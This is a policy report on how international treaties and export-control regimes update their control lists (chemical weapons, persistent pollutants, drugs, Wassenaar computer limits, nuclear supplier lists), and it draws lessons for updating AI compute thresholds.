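| 14 December 2018 | Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 600 |

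Without the objection, the joint proposal would have taken effect after about 360 days, in October 2019. The objection delayed it by eight months, almost all of that spent waiting for the Conference, which normally meets once a year. A third of the members can call a special session, but the proposals went to the regular one in November.

Even so, the changes bound every party 193 days after adoption. The nuclear security amendment of 2005, which required far more of governments, took almost eleven years. Domestic law can still take longer to change. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021), for example, says the changes came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021.

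The last 180 days give governments time to prepare their declarations. They also give a state time to dismantle a facility so that it need not declare it. Costanzi and Koblentz point to the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, that it would demolish the site. If it finished before 7 June 2020, it would have nothing there to declare under the new entries.

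### What stayed off the list, and for how long

According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the first public description of the agents' structures appeared in a 2009 memoir by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme. About nine years passed before any government proposed listing the agents, and about eleven before a listing took effect. The 600 days under Article XV were roughly 15% of those eleven years. For the rest of that time, the procedure was available but no state used it to list the agents.

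Western governments already knew of the programme by the 1990s and chose not to raise the agents in the negotiations that produced the convention. Putting them on Schedule 1 might have exposed how intelligence services had learned of them, and would have revealed a new class of nerve agent to anyone who wanted one. Mirzayanov's book weakened the argument for secrecy but did not settle what the agents were. When the Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, the published structures contradicted one another and the board could not verify any of them. Laboratories working for the OPCW did not have a sample to analyse until after the attack in Salisbury.

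Fear of spreading knowledge still influenced the 2018 proposals. Stewart complained that information about the agent was circulating in unprotected national papers, including Russia's proposal. The joint proposal's examples were long-chain compounds that no published source had connected with Novichoks, so the sponsors could cover the Salisbury agent without pointing to it. A broad family definition can therefore help keep information secret as well as close loopholes.

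The new entries still left gaps. In April 2020, two months before the entries took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz asked the parties to widen the single additional Novichok into a full family, like the two from the joint proposal. They also asked them to list another family that Mirzayanov had described but neither proposal had covered, and recommended a survey of the many known carbamates outside the two listed families.

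In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Kelle reports that the OPCW's analysis found an unscheduled compound that combined structural features of two of the new entries. It therefore appears to belong to the family that Costanzi and Koblentz had asked the parties to add four months earlier. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated. To add the Navalny agent under Article XV, a state would have to submit a new proposal, and the process would take about another 360 days even if no state objected.

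## Stockholm Convention and UN drug treaties: expert review, then a vote

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, experts evaluate a proposed listing within 60 days, and the listing passes if no state objects. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants gives experts a longer and more formal role. A committee reviews each chemical three times, starting with a partly numerical test, before the parties decide whether to list it.

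Persistent organic pollutants are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel far from where people use them. Governments adopted the convention in 2001 with twelve such substances on its lists, including DDT. Its 186 parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and reduce unintentional releases of those in Annex C.

### A test with numbers in it

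Any party may propose a chemical. The convention's secretariat checks that the proposal is complete and sends it to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, a group of 31 experts nominated by governments. The committee first applies four criteria from the Stockholm Convention's *Annex D Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can satisfy the criterion |
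|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is persistent enough in some other way |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the case rests on models or chemical properties and the chemical travels by air | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data that suggest transport |
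| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that point to it |

A concentration factor of 5,000 means that the chemical's concentration in a fish is 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Log Kow measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol used as a substitute for body fat. A value of 5 means that the concentration in the octanol is 100,000 times that in the water.

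A chemical must have all four properties, but it can qualify on each without passing the numerical test. Article 8 also requires the committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way". A government therefore cannot block a listing just by showing that a measured value falls below the threshold.

The numbers in Annex D are harder to change than the lists of chemicals. According to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), the parties can add a chemical by a vote, but they can amend Annex D only by consensus, and an amendment to it binds every party. This rigidity probably does little harm, because the alternative forms of evidence let the committee take account of new science without changing the numbers. A bare threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, would not allow this.

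### Two more reviews and a decision

If a chemical passes the screening, the committee writes a risk profile assessing whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. Lack of full scientific certainty does not stop the process. The committee then prepares a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls, substitutes, and social and economic costs. Finally, it recommends whether to list the chemical and with what exemptions.

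The committee tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. It decided by majority vote at all three stages for the insecticide endosulfan, according to *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. The committee can't permanently block a proposal, because a party may resubmit one that failed the screening and, if the committee sets it aside again, ask the Conference of the Parties to let it proceed.

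When the Conference cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a three-quarters vote, in which abstentions do not count. It first held such a vote in 2015, when India opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and Switzerland called for a vote. The campaign group Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network reports 94 votes in favour, 2 against and 8 abstentions, so 72 of the 96 votes counted would have been enough.

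The one-year period for opting out starts when the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies the parties of the change. A party that does not opt out is bound when the year ends, and one that does can withdraw its opt-out later.

Some states, including India, have reversed this default. Article 25(4) lets a state declare, when it joins the convention, that changes to Annexes A, B and C will bind it only if it ratifies them, as with ordinary treaty amendments.

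A government may also need the opt-out when it supports a listing but its own law is not ready. The European Commission's (2003) proposal for joining the convention would have required the Commission to notify non-acceptance if the EU had not implemented a change within the year. Without that notice, the EU would have breached a rule it supported.

### Chlorpyrifos, from nomination to legal force

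In 2021, the European Union nominated chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can damage children's developing nervous systems. Unlike the Novichoks, it had a large market. *United Nations Environment Programme’s proposal to list chlorpyrifos as POP* (2022), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, put annual worldwide use at about 50,000 tonnes and India's share of production at nearly 48%.

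The committee screened the insecticide in January 2022, and some of the evidence fell short of the criteria. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022* (2022) records that one study of oxygen-free sediment gave a half-life of 144 days, less than the six months required. Concentration factors in fish ranged from 440 to 5,100 and log Kow from 4.7 to 5.2, both mostly below their thresholds. Models did not predict long-range transport, but researchers had found the insecticide in Arctic air, snow, sea ice and wildlife.

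Hu, the Chinese member, said that chlorpyrifos did not appear to meet the criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation. Mishra, the Indian member, disputed the evidence of long-range transport, and both pointed to the chemical's short half-life in air. The chair, Peter Dawson, replied that the word "or" separates the tests for long-range transport, so a chemical need not pass all of them. Mishra then objected on bioaccumulation, but the committee adopted the decision without recording a vote.

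The criteria narrowed the dispute. Members argued about half-lives and Arctic samples, and when the discussion drifted towards the price of substitutes, a Swiss observer could point out that economic questions belonged to later stages. But so many values were close to a threshold that the committee could not decide on the numbers alone. Chlorpyrifos passed because of the alternative evidence, which the committee had to weigh using its judgement.

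IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, reported that the committee put off the risk profile in September 2022 because some members doubted that the amounts carried over long distances did harm. The committee adopted the profile in October 2023. The delay probably did not change the listing date. Even if the committee had adopted the profile in 2022, the next review would have come too late for the May 2023 Conference, and the following Conference was in 2025.

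By September 2024, 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos, and the draft risk management evaluation found substitutes for every use. Several members wanted a ban without exemptions, but the committee recommended exemptions for seven uses: controlling certain pests of rice, citrus, peanuts and sugarcane, plus locusts, cattle ticks, and borers and termites in building foundations. Members from Cameroon and Sierra Leone also asked for exemptions for cotton and maize, which the working group had already rejected because it found that farmers had affordable alternatives. The member from Sierra Leone said the 52 countries he represented might ask the Conference for the maize exemption.

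The Conference met in Geneva the following spring. Governments requested long lists of further exemptions, citing food security and a lack of substitutes proven in their own conditions. Delegates narrowed a general request for agriculture to particular pests on particular crops, but the list still grew to 22 uses, 18 of them for crops. It includes cotton and maize, although the cotton entry does not cover the weevils that had worried Cameroon. The Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) complained that the parties had tripled the number of exemptions without any review by the committee's experts. The count is a crude measure, since an exemption for rice may permit far more spraying than one for teff, but the Conference did grant exemptions that the committee had examined and rejected.

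India's pesticide makers campaigned against the listing with their government's support, according to *India* (2025) in the trade magazine AgriBusiness Global. They did not stop the ban, but they secured exemptions from it.

The Conference agreed the listing on 2 May 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 2 May 2025* (2025). The one-year period started only with the notification to the parties, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), which is dated 16 December 2025. The listing is therefore due to take effect on 16 December 2026, 593 days after the decision. This is almost as long as the entire Novichok procedure took from first proposal to legal force.

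Parties that register for an exemption can use it for five years, until December 2031, and the Conference may extend it by up to five more. Farmers in a country that registers could therefore still legally spray chlorpyrifos about fifteen years after its nomination. India is not bound until it ratifies the change.

### When the committee has the wrong facts

The Conference listed two groups of industrial chemicals at the same meeting. The committee thought it had settled the definition of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are used mainly to soften PVC, but the parties reopened even that. Many of the specialists had gone home by then, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Some military exemptions last until 2041.

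The parties also reopened an existing listing for the first time. In 2023 they had banned UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry assured the committee that it was already switching to substitutes. The industry was mistaken. Nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries had UV-328 in their sealing tape and adhesives, at 8 or 9 grams per plane. Several governments had opted out of the whole listing because they were waiting for such aircraft.

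Ethiopia proposed an exemption, and the Conference granted one until the end of 2030 while strongly urging parties not to use the amendment procedure this way again. Some delegates feared that companies would now ignore the committee and come to the Conference later. That fear is reasonable because the committee depends on companies to report where they use a chemical. But without the exemption, a state could have stayed outside the ban on every other use over a few grams of adhesive, because it can only accept or reject a listing as a whole.

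### How long a listing takes

| Substance | Passed screening | Conference listed it | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2017 | 11 years |
| Endosulfan | 2008 | 2011 | 3 years |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years |
| UV-328 | 2021 | 2023 | 2 years |
| Chlorpyrifos | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |

Most of these listings took two to four years from screening to decision, and the parties then had at least another year before the change bound them. Much of that time is spent waiting for meetings. The committee normally meets once a year, so three separate reviews span about two years. The Conference normally meets every two years, so a short delay in the committee can postpone a decision by two years. In January 2022, when members wanted to wait for a fish study on the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus, Dawson warned that deferral would push the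 Conference's decision from 2023 to 2025.

This pace suits chemicals that stay in the environment for decades, but it would be too slow for compute thresholds. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 243 over the five years that chlorpyrifos took.

By September 2024 the Conference had listed all 22 substances that the committee had recommended, and it added three more in 2025. The exemptions probably helped, because a government that can keep the uses it cares about has less reason to oppose a listing.

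### The same chemical under a consensus rule

The Rotterdam Convention, which has 167 parties, imposes a much lighter duty. A country may export the hazardous chemicals listed in its Annex III only in line with the importing country's decision on whether to accept them, but listing does not ban a chemical. An expert committee checks whether at least two countries, from different regions, have banned or severely restricted the chemical in a way that meets the treaty's criteria. In September 2025, the committee reviewed 35 national notifications and found that many did not meet the criteria, often because the country had not evaluated the risk under its own conditions of use, according to IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*.

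The Conference then has to agree by consensus and cannot vote if consensus fails. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile (white asbestos) met the criteria, but they failed to agree on listing it in 2011 and 2022. In May 2025 many parties supported the listing, but six opposed it and the Conference moved the item to its next agenda, leaving the 2006 finding without legal effect.

Chlorpyrifos allows an unusually close comparison of the two conventions because their Conferences met together in Geneva. On 2 May the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. On 8 May the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it when it is traded, after Russia opposed the listing and disputed that it met the criteria. The Rotterdam Conference considered ten chemicals and deferred eight to its next meeting.

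The conventions also differ in the options they give a government that dislikes a listing. Under the Stockholm Convention it can seek an exemption or opt out, while under the Rotterdam Convention it can protect itself only by blocking the listing for everyone. A Rotterdam listing is also more harmful to producers than the treaty suggests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the Food and Agriculture Organization's pesticide code treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina says private certifiers read a listing as a ban. Observers doubted Argentina's claim because major certifiers had flagged many of the pesticides before any listing.

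In 2023 supporters proposed a new annex for blocked chemicals to get around the problem. It would have applied only to countries that ratified it. Adding it required amending the convention, which takes three quarters of the votes, and the proposal narrowly failed.

### UN drug scheduling

Under the UN drug treaties, expert review also comes before a political vote, but the process is much faster. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers opioids, cannabis and coca, and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines. A state party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A WHO expert committee then assesses the substance and recommends which schedule to place it in.

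The drug treaties state their criteria in words rather than numerical thresholds. Under the 1961 convention, the main test is whether a substance is liable to abuse, and causes ill effects, similar to those of drugs already on the schedules. The criteria under the 1971 convention cover dependence, effects on the nervous system, evidence of abuse and medical usefulness.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, makes the decision, and the two treaties give it different powers:

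| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | More than half of members present and voting | Two thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Freedom to depart from WHO's advice | Accept or reject the recommendation | May also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors |
| When the change binds | When a party receives notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Way out | None | Exceptional circumstances, with minimum controls still in force |

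Under either treaty, a party can also ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

In October 2024 the WHO committee recommended international control of four nitazenes, a family of powerful synthetic opioids. The Commission placed them in Schedule I of the 1961 convention in March 2025. It could act quickly partly because it meets every year, it has far fewer members than the Stockholm Conference, and there was no lawful nitazene industry to protect. The drug treaties also allow medical and scientific use in general, so governments do not have to negotiate exemptions for each substance.

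Cannabis took much longer. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing it from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, which is reserved for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value, while leaving it in Schedule I. The Commission postponed its decision more than once and voted in December 2020, almost two years later. The change passed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It would have fallen nine votes short under the majority rule in the 1971 convention.

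## Wassenaar Arrangement: the annual review by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a supplier regime that decides by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a change. The UN drug commission, by contrast, was able to reclassify cannabis by a margin of two votes. Wassenaar's 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, Turkey and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. They maintain two control lists, the Munitions List for military equipment and the List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies for items such as lasers, machine tools and computers.

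Wassenaar began in 1996 as the replacement for CoCom, a Cold War committee that restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, describe Wassenaar as much looser. CoCom could block a member's exports, whereas each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to grant a licence and may sell what another member has just refused to sell. Members report their refusals to one another within 60 days and their exports of dual-use goods twice a year. They have few other obligations to one another beyond controlling the items on the lists.

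### One year's cycle

Proposals go first to technical specialists in the Experts Group, which handles the lists, while a General Working Group handles policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The specialists weigh evidence as well as wording. For example, before the states dropped a class of silicone fluids from the lists in 2021, they had received extensive market research indicating that non-members had learned to make the fluids.

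The plenary normally meets each December and adopts the proposals that have reached consensus. If one state still objects, the proposal usually has to wait a year. The 2025 plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December. The new lists came out on 5 December with a summary of the changes, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), an export-control bulletin from the University of Liège.

The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), by the Wassenaar Arrangement's chair, Kaifu Atsushi of Japan, gives the year's main results. The states updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer thought had any military significance. The statement mentions no new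 controls. The previous year's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), by Debora Lepre of Italy, reported new controls that included sub-orbital spacecraft and technology for making the metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

Writing the changes into national law can take most of the following year. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) covers the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, and the amended EU list came into force on 15 November 2025. The Commission announced its update for the 2025 decisions in September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

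### What an entry contains and how it changes

The entry for computers, numbered 4A003.b in US regulations, covers digital computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above a stated figure. The 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. Software gets a D, and technology, meaning the know-how to develop, make or use something, gets an E. Terms in quotation marks are defined elsewhere in the regulations, and notes under an entry explain how to measure a property or what the entry excludes.

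Several control thresholds can apply to one product. In 2005 the participating states set one limit for computers and a far lower one for the technology used to build them. Some items also appear on two shorter lists, Sensitive and Very Sensitive. The *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks the two lists with the letters WS and WVS.

When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules that enact each year's changes, it usually includes a reason for them. The following examples are from 2014 and 2023.

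| Kind of change | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New item | Very fast oscilloscopes (2013) | Engineers use them to develop military radar and electronic warfare systems |
| Moved parameter | Limit for one type of semiconductor laser raised from 15 to 25 watts (2021) | Stronger lasers were on sale outside the member states |
| Clarification | In a note on civil marine radar, "used" became "designed" (2021) | What counts is the purpose the radar was built for |
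| Deletion | Magnetic tape recorders for instruments (2013) | The technology was obsolete |

Some deletions correct a mistake. The list once covered aircraft seals made of fluorine-based rubber because experts thought the fluorine made them resist heat and chemicals unusually well. Long testing showed otherwise, and the states removed the seals in 2015, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Other entries stay on the list too long. In 2021, the states deleted technical data on four metal-forming and similar processes. The parameters had not changed in 25 years, and manufacturers were by then using the processes for golf clubs and cars.

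The most common reason for dropping a control is that countries outside the Arrangement can also supply the item. This was the reason for the changes to the controls on silicone fluids and lasers, and for the removal in 2015 of plasma etching machines used to make computer chips. A supplier regime can keep an item from buyers only if its members are the only possible suppliers, so an item may leave the list even though it is still just as useful to an army.

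Changes can also tighten a control. In 2021 the states widened an entry on 3D-printing equipment for making certain turbine parts. The entry now covers equipment designed for superalloys, the durable metals those parts need, whatever parts it is used to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that manufacturers had found new methods that the old wording didn't cover.

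### The limit on exported computers

The entry for computers comes closest to a compute threshold. It sets a limit on computing speed rather than total computation, and that limit has been going out of date since the early 1990s. Both kinds of threshold have to be updated as the same hardware improves.

The first unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. It measured a computer's theoretical speed, which might differ greatly from its speed on a real task. In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500 MTOPS.

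From 1996 the United States set different limits on computer exports for four tiers of countries. Allies in the first tier needed no licence, and exports to the fourth, which included Iran and North Korea, were practically banned. Most of the argument was about the third tier, 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, according to Johnson's (2000) Senate testimony for GAO, Congress's auditing office. The table shows the fastest computer a US company could sell to a civilian buyer in that tier without an individual licence. Until 2000 military buyers faced a lower limit.

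| US policy change | Limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The US limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year. The general US control that followed the Wassenaar list was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then 2,000, with exceptions for many destinations.

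Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. In 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. McLoughlin and Fergusson link the January 2002 increase to Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, which became the new limit.

Slower computers still had military uses. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, well below every limit in the table. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit mainly by how available such computers were. GAO had earlier complained that officials never worked out which military uses they wanted to prevent at each level of performance.

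GAO was right that the reasoning was incomplete, though it is hard to see what a full analysis would have changed. Requiring a licence for a server that anyone can buy elsewhere, or assemble from desktop machines, loses the exporter a sale and denies the buyer very little. The control did have an effect on the most powerful computers. After Washington refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly evaded the rules to get 16 IBM machines for its weapons laboratory at Sarov. Getting them moved to a civilian centre took two years of negotiation.

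### Replacing the unit

Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in its unit, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). A 1995 Stanford University study commissioned by the US government judged MTOPS a poor benchmark. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended dropping it. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

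The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for sound and video. This overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula also undervalued vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were then especially useful for military research. A cluster of ordinary processors could therefore appear as sensitive as a specialised supercomputer.

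Officials considered several replacements from 1999 onwards. One was to count processors, but there was no agreed definition of a processor. Formulas that included memory or the connections between processors required companies to reveal more proprietary data. The government eventually chose a simpler unit, adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others.

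The first limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at a peak of 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a machine built from ordinary processors reached it at 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion. The weights roughly approximated how the two kinds performed on real programs, but they let officials lift controls on the common machines while keeping them on the rare vector machines, which no single MTOPS limit could do.

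The United States proposed the limit at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and the states agreed to it, along with the new formula, that December. The negotiation took eight months, but by then ten years had passed since the Stanford study. It was obvious that a number was too low once desktop computers began to exceed it, but agreeing that the unit was wrong and choosing a replacement took much longer.

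Conversion was also difficult because US regulations used MTOPS in several other places. For each old figure, the bureau looked for a chip that scored about the same, calculated its performance under the new formula and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The bureau also found a 500 MTOPS figure, in a clause about licence processing, that officials had overlooked each time they raised the main limit. Legislators who repeat a compute threshold in several laws are likely to have the same trouble.

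Adjusted peak performance, the new unit, has also become outdated. It ignores numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which developers mostly use to train AI models, so the United States uses other parameters for AI chips.

### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

| Wassenaar states agreed | Limit (WT) | US limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 1.5 | June 2011 |
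| December 2011 | 3.0 | July 2012 |
| December 2013 | 8.0 | August 2014 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 | September 2016 |
| December 2021 | 70 | March 2023 |

The limit was 29 WT before the last of these rises. The official reasons for the rises have been similar. For 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) cites processors with four, eight or more cores, each faster than before. In 2021, the reason was that large servers for banks, hospitals and genetic research were already close to 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips.

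This time the states left room for "a few years' growth" before the next adjustment. The bureau expected the rise from 29 to 70 WT not to change the number of licence applications, since it only kept pace with the market.

A margin like that is an easy way to make an annual procedure keep up, but how long it lasts depends on how fast the technology advances. From 2005 to 2021 the limit grew 93-fold, or about 33% a year. At that pace, a 2.4-fold rise, such as from 29 to 70, lasts about three years. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, the same margin would run out in less than seven months, before the next plenary.

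### The congressional waiting period

American law adds a step that Wassenaar does not require. In the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress made exporters notify the government before they sent a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of the departments consulted objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, their possible military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

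The six-month wait after notifying Congress was long given how quickly computers improved. In July 1999 President Clinton notified Congress that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. On 1 February 2000, when the wait ended, the administration announced the next rise, to 12,500 MTOPS. That rise took effect on 14 August, and on 30 August the administration notified Congress of more changes. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

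The act also required the president to use the old unit. Its text, in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, refers to a computer's "composite theoretical performance", the formula behind MTOPS. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the statute required them, so he kept them. The House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing these provisions. Three years later the Bush administration introduced weighted teraflops through the ordinary report to Congress, without a new law.

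The waiting period still applied in 2023, when the Commerce Secretary reported to Congress on 13 January and the 70 WT limit took effect on 14 March. But it accounted for only two of the fifteen months between the Wassenaar decision and the American change. The report went to Congress thirteen months after the decision, and the report on the 1.5 WT limit had taken fourteen. The wait mattered little in 2014, when the computer limit took effect on 30 August and the rest of that year's list changes on 4 August.

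Congress probably did not learn much from the February 2006 report, which introduced both a new unit and a new limit. GAO concluded that the report did not fully address the three subjects the law required. Legislators need a good report to decide whether to object during the waiting period.

### Speed, and the case for consensus

Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, which attributes the delay to the need for unanimity among 42 states and the single plenary each year. The computer limit moved faster, probably because nearly every change relaxed it. Manufacturers in every exporting country gained from a higher limit, and few governments had a reason to resist. A new control costs some manufacturers sales, and under a consensus rule their government can block it. An AI body that decided by consensus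 would therefore probably find it easier to raise a compute threshold than to lower one.

That is a serious weakness where efficiency gains make a lower threshold necessary. Still, consensus has advantages for export controls. If one country restricts a product and another sells it, the buyer is no worse off and the first country's companies have lost the business. The United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, had an agreement on export limits for them. In 1993 the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. For a time the two countries had different limits for the same machines, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

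A shared list keeps members' export rules aligned as long as governments enact it promptly. In *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security said one reason for skipping public comment was that delay would put American rules out of step with those of other members and cause friction between them. The bureau's change came eighteen months after the Wassenaar decision, which weakens this argument.

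Consensus also means that no member has to enforce a control it has rejected. This makes membership acceptable to states that disagree about many things, and it may help explain why the list has spread. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members, have adopted similar controls. But any member can use its veto for reasons unrelated to the technology. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, other members have looked for ways around Russia's objections.

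A state can adopt stricter rules than the list requires. When the members removed certain flight-control software and technology in 2012, the United States kept them under national control, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) records. It later extended that control to June 2015 while it tried to persuade the others to restore theirs. It had more success with some microwave components that it had controlled alone. The other members agreed to list them in December 2013, and the bureau then deleted its separate entries.

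## Nuclear Suppliers Group and Australia Group: keeping two other supplier lists current

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group also hold a yearly plenary and decide by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including Russia and China. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Unlike Wassenaar, each group works alongside treaties that nearly every state has joined.

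### Defining a phrase in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article III.2 of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. A party may sell them nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce material such as plutonium, only if the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and record checks the IAEA uses to try to make sure nobody diverts the material to weapons. The treaty never defines "especially designed or prepared", so a pump maker could not tell from the text whether a particular pump counted.

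Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to define which exports would require safeguards. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), its members agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding. Instead, each government declared to the others that it would apply the agreed list through its own export law, and most sent the same declaration to the IAEA. They called it the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

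Some entries have numerical thresholds. Deuterium for reactors, usually supplied as heavy water, is controlled once a country receives more than 200 kg of deuterium atoms in a calendar year. Heavy water is about a fifth deuterium by mass, so the threshold is about a tonne of it.

According to its own records, the Committee revised the list 13 times between 1974 and 2025, or about once every four years, not counting a correction of minor errors in 2009. It could do this without changing the treaty's wording because the drafters had left a phrase open to interpretation. A figure written into a treaty, such as the 2 kg of plutonium in the physical protection convention, leaves far less room for interpretation.

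The latest revision appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), which the agency circulated on 21 November. The Committee added equipment for three more methods of producing or upgrading heavy water. It also deleted an entry on infrared analysers, because the analysers used in heavy-water plants are not specially designed for them. All 39 member governments, including Russia's and Ukraine's, agreed to the changes.

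Some of these changes may have waited two years for publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)* reports that the Committee amended the list on 28 November 2023, yet no new version came out between February 2020 and November 2025. The Committee itself dates the amendment to November 2025. It agreed an earlier amendment in June 2006 but did not publish it until February 2008.

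### Two nuclear lists and a three-year publication cycle

India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded suppliers that existing controls were too weak. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, adds that the United States doubted the Zangger list was complete, and that France could not join the Committee because it had not signed the treaty. The suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now maintains a trigger list and a dual-use list.

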